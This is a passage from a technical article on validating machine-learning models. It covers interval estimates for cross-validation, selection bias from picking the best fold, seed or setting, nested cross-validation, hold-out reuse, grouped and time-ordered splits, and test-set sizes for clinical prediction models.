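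The main drawback is the computing time. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* puts the number of model fits at Lk(k + 1)/2 for L shuffles and k folds, after removing duplicates. With 200 shuffles, that is 3,000 fits for five folds and 11,000 for ten. The five-fold version would take 50 minutes for a model that trains in one second, and 50 hours for one that trains in a minute.

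For some methods, the same 2026 paper reduces this to a single fit. In penalized regression, the predictions on the training cases are a fixed linear function of the labels, ŷ = Hy, where the matrix H depends only on the features and the penalty. If a fold I is left out, the errors on its cases are

(1 − H_II)⁻¹(y_I − ŷ_I)

where H_II is the part of H for those cases and 1 stands for the identity matrix. For a single case, this is its ordinary residual divided by 1 − H_ii. The formula also works for pairs of folds, so one fit on the full data supplies every error that the Bates interval needs.

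It covers ridge regression and smoothing splines, among others, but only with squared-error loss, so it does not help with a classifier scored by accuracy, as in the example. The formula saves the most time with many folds. With few folds, the matrix calculations can take longer than refitting, and the paper gives a rule for when the formula is faster.

### Coverage on some 1,800 datasets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) contains the largest test of the simple intervals. Roth withheld half the rows of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether a nominal 95% interval contained the AUC measured on the withheld half. Across about 1,800 datasets and three algorithms, naive z intervals contained that AUC about 55% of the time and naive t intervals about 70%.

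These figures are somewhat too pessimistic because the reference AUC is also an estimate. It comes from as many rows as the cross-validation average, so it is about equally noisy, and the standard deviation of their difference is about √2 times that of either one. Even a perfect 95% interval for the true AUC would contain such a reference only about 83% of the time. Step 4 of the Bates method subtracts this same noise.

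But the noisy reference explains only a small part of the shortfall. For five independent, normally distributed fold scores, noise in the reference would reduce the coverage of naive z intervals from 88% to 76%, still far above 55%. Both of Roth's figures are consistent with a typical distance of about 2.3 naive standard errors between the average and the reference. Removing the reference noise would reduce this distance to about 2.1, and z intervals would then cover the true AUC roughly 60% of the time. The remaining error could come from correlated folds, the smaller training sets of the fold models, or differences between those models and the one that produced the reference.

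Coverage was 57% for datasets below 200 rows and 56% for those above 5,000. Roth takes this as evidence of a structural fault in the variance estimate rather than a small-sample problem. That may be right, but the reference noise shrinks at the same rate as the intervals, so it would also lower coverage at every size.

Roth then compared six methods on 1,761 datasets, with three repetitions of five-fold cross-validation:

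| Method | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Naive z | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Naive t | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau-Bengio correction | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Corrected resampled t, with the same variance | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Bootstrap, 500 samples | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Undivided standard deviation | 87.4% | 86.5% |

Roth recommends the undivided standard deviation, but the table does not show that it beats the Nadeau-Bengio correction with t. For one run of five folds, the two intervals are nearly the same width (± 11.0 and ± 10.4 in the example), so their coverage should be similar. The coverage figures of 75.9% and 75.5% fit the correction with the smaller multiplier of 1.96, which would give ± 7.4. Roth says that the two versions of the correction match because their different critical values happen to cancel. But with the same variance estimate, the larger critical value must give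 a wider interval, so it is hard to explain why the two versions have identical coverage for both algorithms.

Roth attributes the poor result for the bootstrap to the instability of decision trees, but duplicated cases are also a likely cause. A bootstrap sample contains many cases more than once. If the analyst then divides it into folds, copies of the same case can land in both the training and test parts, and a decision tree can memorize them. In a separate experiment by Roth, duplicated cases raised the scores of decision trees much more than those of logistic regression.

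### When a simple interval is enough

An interval based on individual errors can be valid for a less ambitious target. Bayle and colleagues (2020), whose result O'Connell and Speiser discuss, divide the standard deviation of the n individual errors by √n. In the example, this gives a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/199), or about 2.5 points, and a 95% interval of ±5.0 points. This interval is almost the same as the naive z interval because the fold scores happen to vary about as much as expected from sampling noise.

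This interval targets R̄, the average true performance of the five models fitted in this run. It does not need to allow for these 200 cases being unusually good or bad for training, because that affects R̄ as well. The result holds for large samples and requires a form of stability in which replacing one training case has very little effect on the loss for a new case, after subtracting the model's average loss.

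When the simple interval is used for μ_160, it leaves out the effects of training. In the simulation by O'Connell and Speiser where these effects made up 45% of the main part of the variance, a nominal 95% interval without them would cover the true value about 85% of the time. The effects can also be negative, which makes the simple interval wider than necessary. They disappear in large samples when the model minimizes the same loss that the study reports. Bates and colleagues doubt that the stability condition always holds with few cases or many features, where the errors in their own simulations are largest.

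### Which interval to report

The Bates interval is the best choice for a model that trains quickly on a few hundred cases, because it measures the error of cross-validation on the data at hand and its coverage has been close to nominal in most tests.

If 3,000 fits are too many, the Nadeau-Bengio interval with the t distribution is a reasonable substitute. Readers can also calculate it from a published paper, because it requires only the fold standard deviation and the number of folds. Its half-width is 1.86 times that standard deviation for five folds and 1.04 times for ten. The interval is better justified for repeated random splits, where k in the formula is the number of splits.

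The simple interval of Bayle and colleagues suits large datasets and stable models, provided the report says that the interval describes the models fitted in this run. With five folds, the naive z interval is too narrow even when the scores are independent, so there is little reason to use it. All these methods assume independent cases. If patients contribute several images each, analysts should keep each patient's images in one fold and calculate the variance by patient.

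The 92.5% from fold 5 cannot narrow any of these intervals, because it is already one of the five scores used to compute them. Including it raised the fold standard deviation from 4.3 to 5.6 points. On its own, it gives no information about the variation between folds.

The 92.5% cannot be used to check an interval either. It lies outside both naive intervals, but so does the 77.5% from fold 1. The intervals are meant to contain a true accuracy, and scores on 40 cases will often fall outside them.

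## Scores raised by choosing models, seeds or folds

All the intervals for the example assume that nobody used the scores to decide what to report. The model with the highest score usually got it partly by being better than the others and partly because its test cases happened to suit it, so a score picked for being the highest is too high on average. This upward shift, called selection bias, occurs even if every score was unbiased before the choice.

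### The best of five folds

Suppose all five fold models in the example have a true accuracy of 85% and their scores are independent. Each score then has a standard deviation of 5.65 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

85 + 1.16 × 5.65 ≈ 91.6%

An exact calculation with whole numbers of correct predictions gives 91.3%. Any one fold has a 13% chance of reaching 37 out of 40 (92.5%), so the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about one half. If the analysts reported fold 5 because it was the highest, their 92.5% is about the top score to expect from five equally good models.

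The exact figures for other numbers of scores are:

| Independent scores on 40 cases each | Expected best score | Chance that at least one reaches 92.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 13% |
| 2 | 88.2% | 24% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 93.1% | 75% |
| 20 | 94.5% | 94% |

The scores are only approximately independent, because the models share training cases. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the expected gap between the best score and the mean is multiplied by √(1 − r), because variation shared by all the scores doesn't change the differences between them. An r of 0.2 would reduce the gap from 6.6 points to 5.9. Differences in difficulty between folds, such as the easy fold 10 of UrbanSound8K, widen the gap.

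Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a version of the argument that does not assume a normal distribution. If k settings have the same true error, and their estimates are independent and equally likely to fall above or below it, the lowest estimate falls below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 97% for five settings.

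### Settings, features, stopping points and seeds

The same reasoning applies to the many things analysts choose besides folds. The size of the bias depends on how many alternatives they compare, how noisy each score is, and how strongly the scores are correlated.

Scores for different settings usually rise and fall together because analysts test the settings on the same cases. If ten settings are all 85% accurate and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, then for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on only about two cases in 40. The best of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard error on fold 5 is 5.65 points, so the best setting there scores on average 1.54 × 5.65 × √0.2, or 3.9 points, too high. For the average over all 200 cases, the same calculation gives 1.7 points.

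| What the analysts chose | Score they looked at | Bias in the cross-validation average | Bias in the reported fold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten settings | The five-fold average | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| One of ten settings | Fold 5 only | 0.8 points | 3.9 points |
| The fold to report | All five fold scores | None | 6.6 points |
| One of ten settings, separately for each fold | Scores within that fold's training part | None | None |

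In the first row, fold 5 has the same expected bias as the average because the choice treats all five folds alike. A fold included in that average is therefore not a clean test, even if the analysts named it in advance and never looked at it separately. In the second row, only one of the five folds has a raised score, so the average rises by a fifth as much as that fold's score. If analysts tune on the average and then report the best fold, the first and third biases add up to 8.3 points.

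These choices don't bias the score on a fold set aside before cross-validation until someone acts on that score. If the analysts are disappointed by the hold-out score, train a second model and report the better of the two results, they are selecting on the hold-out set. With two equally good models and the same correlation of 0.8, this adds about 1.4 points to the reported score.

Early stopping selects one of the versions of a network that training produces, perhaps hundreds. Successive versions make nearly the same predictions, so there are far fewer independent chances of a high score than there are versions. Choosing a seed can raise the score only if the algorithm has random elements or the seed also changes the split. Choosing the performance measure can also make a result look better. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 100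 datasets using six common measures. The winner depended on the measure for 31% of the datasets.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes the bias from tuning by treating the tuning as part of training. Each test fold then scores a model whose settings the analysts chose without it. With 200 cases, ten settings and five folds at both levels, the steps are:

1. Leave out fold 1 and put its 40 cases aside.
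2. Divide the other 160 cases into five inner folds of 32.
3. Run ordinary cross-validation on the inner folds for each of the ten settings, and record the ten averages.
4. Take the setting with the highest average and train a model with it on all 160 cases.
5. Score that model on fold 1.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with each of the other folds left out, and average the five scores.
7. To get a model for use, run the same search on all 200 cases and train with the setting that wins.

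The inner averages are too high, for the reason already given, but they serve only to choose a setting. Any feature selection and early stopping also belong in the inner part. The nested average estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the search, when given 160 cases, so it isn't a problem if the five searches pick different settings.

The search takes 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 training runs, and the final model takes another 51. Tuning and scoring on the same folds would take only those 51.

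*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Stone described nested cross-validation in 1974, before it had that name, as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". The Bates interval is also called nested cross-validation, but its purpose is to estimate the width of an error bar.

### Experiments on pure noise

To measure the bias, Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets that imitated studies of gene activity. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features. The features were unrelated to the classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. For each dataset, they tuned a classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error, as some published studies did at the time.

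Varma and Simon tried two classifiers. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average profile and has one setting, which controls how many genes it uses. Its lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. The support vector machine had two settings, and its lowest cross-validation error averaged 41.7%. That error was below 30% on 22.2% of the datasets according to the results table, or 38% according to the abstract.

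Nested cross-validation removed the optimistic bias and gave an average error of 54.2% for shrunken centroids. Varma and Simon attribute the 4.2 points above chance to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that cannot be the reason, because more training data does not help on pure noise. A more likely cause is that the outer loop left out one sample at a time, so the left-out sample's class was always the smaller one in training. The same problem, in a more severe form, gives the majority rule 0% accuracy under leave-one-out.

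### Tuning too far

Tuning can also make the model itself worse. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a classifier on each of 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases, using four-fold cross-validation. The average cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the search began to fit noise in the sample.

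They found the same problem on 13 standard benchmarks. One version of their classifier had a single scale for all features, and another had a separate scale for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse, but it was significantly better on only one benchmark and significantly worse on most. On the heart dataset, which has 13 features, the second version had a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the first, even though the second scored better on the tuning criterion.

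Cawley and Talbot measured the bias in the reported error of the simpler version, which has only two settings. They tuned the settings either once on all the data before ten-fold cross-validation, or separately inside each fold. Tuning once on all the data made the error look between 0.02 and 1.19 points lower, and the difference was significant on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The bias was largest on the breast cancer dataset, where the two error rates were 26.3% and 27.5%. In another experiment on that dataset, three classifiers, all tuned properly, were within about 0.2 points of each other.

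These biases are much smaller than the 12 points that Varma and Simon found. The benchmarks had 140 to 1,300 training cases and at most 60 features, so the scores were less noisy. The features also carried a real signal, so a search could pick models that were actually better rather than ones that scored well by chance.

A small bias can still distort a comparison if it is larger for one method than for another. In a protocol that was common at the time, researchers tuned on the first five of 100 splits and used the median settings for all 100. Cawley and Talbot found that this inflated one classifier's scores significantly more than another's on five of the 13 benchmarks. The inflation was greatest when tuning was least reliable, because taking the median hid how much the individual searches varied.

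### Sample size and feature selection

In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019), Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with 20 to 1,000 samples and five validation methods. Each dataset had 50 features. The procedure selected ten of them, then tuned a support vector machine or a logistic regression. They ran each combination 50 times and compared the accuracies with the 50% expected from guessing.

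| Feature selection | Tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On all the data | On all the data | Above 50% even with 1,000 samples |
| On all the data | Inside each fold | Significantly above 50% at every sample size |
| Inside each fold | On all the data | Significantly above 50% at 56% of sample sizes for the support vector machine, 2% for logistic regression |
| Inside each fold | Inside each fold | About 50% at all sizes |
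| On the training part of a single split | On the training part of a single split | About 50% at all sizes |

Vabalas and colleagues call the method in the first row "K-fold CV", but its bias comes from selecting and tuning beforehand, not from the folds. The bias was largest in the smallest samples.

Feature selection inflated scores more than tuning did because it offers far more ways to fit noise. There are about ten billion ways to pick ten features out of 50, whereas tuning the support vector machine involved 49 combinations of settings. The effect can be smaller on real data. Roth found that selecting features before splitting raised the AUC by only 0.001 on average across 72 datasets with fewer features than cases. Across 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases, the average increase was 0.018, and the largest increases were about 0.10.

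Vabalas and colleagues also ran a version in which ten of the 50 features differed between the classes. With both nested cross-validation and a single hold-out set, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with 700 samples. Selecting and tuning on all the data hid this improvement. It often produced scores of 100% with fewer than 60 samples, so classification seemed most accurate with the smallest samples.

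Published results show a similar pattern. Among 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, with a median of 80 participants, smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70. Vabalas and colleagues suspect that faulty validation caused this. But scores from small studies are also noisier, so if researchers and journals prefer high scores, the published ones would be too high even if every study had validated its model correctly.

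### Selection across 2,000 datasets

Roth measured the effect of selection on ordinary datasets, with a median of about 1,900 rows. In the main experiment, the biased procedure tried up to 19 configurations of random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees, and reported the one with the highest test AUC. The baseline picked one configuration at random and scored it by cross-validation.

| Configurations tried | Average difference in AUC |
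|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 |
| 2 | −0.002 |
| 5 | +0.022 |
| 10 | +0.040 |
| 15 | +0.043 |
| 19 | +0.044 |

The 0.040 difference is partly a real improvement and partly bias from selecting a lucky score. Some configurations are better than others, so the best of ten will usually beat one picked at random on new data too.

The first row is also a problem, because with one configuration there is nothing to select and the difference should be zero. Roth attributes the −0.021 to noise, but noise would largely cancel out over 2,047 datasets, and this average is about 25 standard errors below zero. The two procedures must differ in some way besides selection. The change from row to row is therefore more reliable than the value in any one row, and going from one configuration to ten raises the AUC by 0.061.

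A test of choosing among algorithms had a similar offset of 0.013, whether there were 1, 5 or 11 to choose from. Using the test score to decide when to stop training added 0.008.

The size of the effect differed between two experiments on seeds. In one, reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the mean raised the AUC by 0.045. In the other, it raised the AUC by 0.016 for random forests and not at all for logistic regression, which has no random elements. Trying 100 seeds instead of ten raised the gain for random forests to only 0.026.

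For the best of ten seeds to score 0.045 above the average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.029. Roth measured how much random forests vary from seed to seed and found a median spread of 0.0027. If the seed also changed the split in the first experiment, that could explain a spread ten times as large.

Roth also repeated both kinds of selection on subsamples of different sizes:

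| Rows | Best configuration | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 100 | +0.083 | +0.105 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 500 | +0.049 | +0.060 |
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

The gains are largest in small samples, as expected. Roth concludes that the seed effect is pure noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and vanishes by 5,000 rows, but the figures do not fit that rule well. Between 500 and 2,000 rows, the effect should have halved but hardly changed. Between 2,000 and 5,000, it should have fallen by about a third but fell by almost nine-tenths. The last two rows of the table come from a different group of 152 larger datasets, which may explain this drop.

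Roth uses the seed effect to estimate that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing a configuration on datasets of median size. This estimate assumes that all seeds lead to equally good models, and it depends on which seed experiment supplies the figure. If luck adds 0.016 instead of 0.045, it accounts for only about 40% of the 0.040 gain. The gain that remains at 10,000 rows is probably mostly real, because test scores on that many rows contain little noise.

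### When nesting is unnecessary

Selection bias matters less to someone who only wants the best model, because the ranking is still right if every candidate's score is too high by the same amount. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared nested with "flat" cross-validation, which uses the same folds to tune the algorithms and to rank them. They chose an algorithm on half of each of 115 datasets, tested the choice on the other half, and repeated this six times.

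The two methods chose the same algorithm in 71% of cases with three candidates and 62% with twelve. When they disagreed, the choice usually made little difference. On average, the gap in accuracy between the two choices was smaller than the error of the nested estimate. That is a fairly loose standard for calling a difference irrelevant, but a practitioner could not have detected a smaller difference with the same data. Always using random forests, the best algorithm overall, failed this standard, so choosing between algorithms was still worthwhile.

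Wainer and Cawley tested algorithms with at most three settings each, and they expect flat cross-validation to be less safe when some candidates have many more settings than others. Their own results show signs of this, since gradient boosting, which had the most settings, ranked first among the twelve algorithms by flat scores but third by nested ones. They also say that their conclusion does not apply to researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. The conclusion concerns only the choice of a model, and the winner's flat score is still too high to report as its accuracy.

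Eve and colleagues argue that a tuning search that uses only the training part belongs to the procedure under test. In their view, any optimism in its validation scores is part of how that procedure performs, so there is no bias to remove. This is compatible with everything above. If optimistic validation scores lead the search to a poor setting, the resulting model will do worse on the left-out fold, as it would in real use. The outer score measures that drop in performance correctly, while the search's own validation score remains too high. If the analysts in the example tuned only within folds 1 to 4 and named fold 5 in advance, tuning is no reason to discount the 92.5%.

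### What repeated looks cost

A single hold-out set takes less computation than nested cross-validation, but analysts usually look at it more than once. If they fix a list of models before the first look, the correction is simple. Under a standard bound, 185 cases are enough to put one model's score within 10 percentage points of its true accuracy with 95% confidence, and 415 are enough to do so for 100 models at once.

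Inflated scores are harder to correct when analysts use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Suppose the labels of a 40-case hold-out set are coin flips, and an analyst tests 100 models that also guess at random. The best of them will score about 70%. The analyst can get a higher score by reversing the predictions of every model that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 100. Each model is now right on about 56% of the hold-out cases on average, and the majority vote is right on about 90%, but it would still be right on only half of new cases.

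Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable hold-out set to prevent this. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the hold-out set only through an algorithm named Thresholdout. For each model that the analyst submits, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the model's score on the training data and on the hold-out data.
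2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, return the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, return the hold-out score with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The threshold is also slightly random, so the analyst cannot work out the hold-out score by testing many similar models. The number of looks that confirm the training score can grow exponentially with the size of the hold-out set, but the number that reveal overfitting must grow slightly more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as the method's main limitation and proposes an alternative that returns only yes-or-no answers.

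The guarantee is of little use to a small study. For 100 models, a budget of one, and answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires about 1.4 million hold-out cases. Proofs of this kind tend to greatly overestimate the number needed, so the method may work with far fewer, but the theorem's guarantee would not cover a hold-out set of 40 cases.

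Another of their results, more useful at this scale, is that after an analyst has seen an answer that could have taken N values, the next test is at most N times as likely to mislead as it would have been on fresh data. An accuracy on 40 cases can take 41 values, so if a final test has a 1% chance of passing a bad model, one earlier look at the exact accuracy could raise that chance to as much as 41%. A look that reveals only whether the model passed a mark set in advance could at most double it, to 2%. Analysts who must check a small hold-out set before the final test should therefore have someone else run the check and tell them only "pass" or "fail".

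## What an independent test set adds

All the scores in the example come from the same 200 cases. If those cases are unusual, perhaps because they all come from one hospital, the training folds and the test fold are unusual in the same way, and neither the 85.0% nor the 92.5% will show it. Other test data may show it, depending on how much they differ from the original dataset.

### Three grades of test data

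The weakest kind of independent test set is a random part of the dataset, locked away before any analysis. It shares the flaws of the rest of the data, so it is mainly useful for checking the analysts' decisions. Nested cross-validation repeats only the choices that analysts wrote into their code, so it cannot repeat a decision to drop odd-looking cases after seeing a plot or to abandon an earlier model. A locked set shows how the final model performs on cases that had no influence on those decisions. But Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call "independent" a misnomer for such a set, even if it shares no patients with the rest of the data, because both come from the same dataset.

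A new sample, such as the next patients to arrive at the same hospital, also tests the original data collection. If one annotator assigned a label too readily, or the software stored some records twice, random folds put the fault in both the training and test cases, but a separately collected sample may not have that fault. For a model that only this hospital will use, new patients from the same hospital are the right test.

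The strongest test uses data from another place or time. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) describes testing on the original population as a check on reproducibility and overfitting, and testing on patients from elsewhere or from another period as a check on transportability. In one test of transportability, Collins and a colleague compared two scores for the risk of heart disease. The Framingham score, which British guidance recommended at the time, overestimated the risk for men of all ages. Cross-validation on the data used to develop the score could not have revealed this, because it compares predictions only with the outcomes of the patients in that data.

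### Shared patients and recordings

Random folds can also give a false result without any tuning. Suppose the 200 cases are images of both eyes of 100 patients. If one eye is in the test fold, the chance that the other is in the four training folds is 160/199, or about 80%. Suppose also that the models partly learn to recognise patients, so that they get 87.5% right when they have trained on the other eye but only 75% right for new patients. The expected accuracy on every fold is then

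0.80 × 87.5% + 0.20 × 75% = 85%

The cross-validation average and the single-fold score would both be about ten points too high, and their agreement would not reveal the problem. Setting aside 40 random images before the analysis would not help either, because about 80% of them would still have a partner among the other 160.

Grouped folds solve this by assigning whole patients, rather than individual images, to folds. Each fold then holds both eyes of 20 patients, and both scores estimate the 75% that applies to new patients. The right group depends on how people will use the model. A model meant for new hospitals should be tested on whole hospitals left out of training.

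There is little evidence on how large this effect usually is. On one dataset of advertisement clicks, Roth found that random folds gave an AUC about 0.01 higher than grouped folds. Roth expects larger effects for patients and customers but could not measure them, because most public benchmark datasets no longer include the columns that identify people. Without those columns, readers cannot form grouped folds themselves.

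Collins and colleagues recommend a version of grouped folds called internal-external cross-validation. It leaves out one hospital, region or study at a time, and the final model still uses all the data. Their example is ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. The data cover 74,944 patients in nine UK regions. When each region was left out in turn, the AUC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77, which is good evidence that the model works across the country.

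*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024), a later article in the same series, describes this study differently. It counts 66,705 patients as development data and 8,239 from London as a separate validation set, with an AUC of 0.77. The two groups add up to the same 74,944 patients, so London was either one of nine folds or a held-out region. Its AUC is separate from the regional results only if it was held out.

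### Data ordered in time

A deployed model can learn only from past cases, but random folds also let a model train on cases that came after the ones it predicts. If conditions change over time, this makes the test too easy. Walk-forward evaluation avoids the problem because the analyst trains on the earliest cases and tests on the next block, then adds that block to the training data and tests on the one after it.

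Roth compared the two methods on 129 datasets with time-related column names. The early walk-forward models have little training data, which would lower their scores even if nothing changed over time. Roth therefore ran a control with the same training sizes but the rows in random order. The temporal effect is the control's AUC minus the walk-forward AUC.

| Datasets | Number | Average temporal effect | Datasets with a positive effect |
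|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Columns that only sound like dates | 23 | +0.002 | Not given |

The currency data serve to check the method, since past prices should barely help predict future ones in any order. The result for genuine timestamps is less solid than its average of 0.023 suggests. Only eight of the 14 effects are positive, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about 40% of the time. The largest effect, from credit card fraud data, was 0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on all 284,000. If the average includes the subsample figure, using the full data would reduce it to about 0.015. Roth also found effects of 0.02 to 0.03 for electricity prices, a drug directory and road safety. Changes over time can matter, but 14 datasets are too few to say how large an effect to expect in a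 new study.

Forecasters routinely split data by time. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviews six contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and finds that successful entrants in all six held out a final period as long as the one they had to forecast. They used this period many times to choose features and settings without much sign of overfitting. One possible reason is that Kaggle also scored their entries on further hidden data, so they would have seen a worse score there if they were overfitting.

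Collins and colleagues advise against a single split by time when developing a clinical model. Training on the older patients produces a model that reflects outdated care, while testing on them shows only how the model would have performed in the past. This objection applies to leaving recent patients out of the final model, which walk-forward evaluation does not require. Analysts can use walk-forward evaluation to measure the effect of time and then train the final model on all the data.

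### New test sets for old image benchmarks

In the best-known test on new samples, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for about a decade. They took the images from the original sources and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

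Later papers often blame the drop on overuse of the old test sets. Roth, for example, cites it as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the drop into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which arises because researchers chose models by their scores on the old test images
- the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder on average
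- sampling error, which is at most about one point with 10,000 images

The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new images, and the later models' lead grew. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If reuse were the main cause of the lower scores, later models should have adapted most to the old images and lost part of their lead on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, but noted that reuse might still have inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount.

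They also showed that the scores depend on which images are chosen. Crowd workers had judged whether each candidate image matched its label. On images that an average of 73% of workers accepted, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. At an average of 85%, it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. Average accuracy therefore varied by 14 points across three sets that all had correct labels and came from the same pool.

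Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a reason why the new ImageNet images were harder. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by acceptance rate, but they had estimated each rate from only about ten workers. An image that nine out of ten workers accept may be a clear one that was rejected once by chance, or a less clear one that got a few extra acceptances by chance. The new candidates had not yet gone through ImageNet's quality filter, so more of those with a given rate were less clear images.

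Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image. The average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with earlier figures of 71% and 73%. Correcting for the mismatch between old and new images reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The remaining drop could come from other differences between the images, reuse of the old test set, or both.

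If a team collects new test cases for a small study and the score falls, it should check whether the new cases went through the same inclusion and labelling rules as the original ones before blaming overfitting. It should also check this when the score is good, because dropping unclear cases from the test set can raise accuracy by several points.

### Reuse of test sets in competitions

Competitions let researchers study test-set reuse without a change in the data. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the contest, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. The split is usually random, so a public score well above the private one suggests that contestants have fitted their models to the public cases.

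Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little overfitting of this kind. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points, and it was positive about as often as negative. In the four with the most submissions (up to 35,247), the gap was about one point or less even among the top tenth of submissions.

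Five of the 34 had larger gaps. In one, the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. Three others had a public or private part of only 90, 100 or 209 cases. The last had about 4,000 cases, all brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as exceptions and suggest using at least about 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting through reuse. A fold of 40 cases is smaller than the test sets in any of the exceptions, so the reassuring result does not apply to small studies.

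More recent papers support the general finding. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the lack of overfitting deeply surprising and stresses that rankings held up on new data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move together during a competition, though both can vary considerably.

### How many test cases are enough

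For a 95% margin of error of d on either side, a test set of independent cases needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases, where p is the expected accuracy.

| Margin | Cases needed at 85% accuracy | Cases needed at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 196 | 385 |
| ± 3 points | 545 | 1,068 |
| ± 2 points | 1,225 | 2,401 |

An analyst who expects accuracy to fall on new data should plan for the lower accuracy. If it fell to 75%, the margin of error with 196 cases would be 6.1 points instead of 5.

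The last column is enough for any accuracy, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. Dougherty and Dalton (2013), in *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*, give the corresponding guarantee that the typical error of a score on m held-out cases is at most 1/√(4m), for any model and population. For 40 cases, this limit is 7.9 percentage points.

These numbers also apply only when each person contributes one case. If each patient contributes two images and the correlation between their results is 0.5, the test set needs 294 images from 147 patients instead of 196 cases.

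### Counting events in clinical studies

Clinical researchers often plan a test set by the number of events, meaning patients who have the outcome the model predicts. A common rule is to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate the AUC, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred. If half the cases in the example are positive, fold 5 has about 20 of each kind, and the whole dataset only just meets the requirement for the AUC. If one case in ten were positive, a test set would need 1,000 people to include 100 events.

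Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the patients. They simulated 100 test sets of 100 patients for a COVID-19 model whose predicted risks were exactly right. At a predicted risk of 90%, the calibration curves' estimates of the actual risk ranged from about 60% to 100%.

They then calculated how many patients a new test of ISARIC 4C would need, assuming that 43% would deteriorate:

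| What the study should estimate | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, to within 0.05 either way | 347 | 149 |
| Ratio of observed to predicted events | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope, to within 0.15 either way | 949 | 408 |

The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate. It needs the most patients of the three, with 2,137 required to estimate it to within 0.1. The rule of 100 events would give only 233 patients here, too few even for the AUC. A study that reports only accuracy or AUC needs fewer patients, but it will not show whether 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

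### Whether to hold out part of a small dataset

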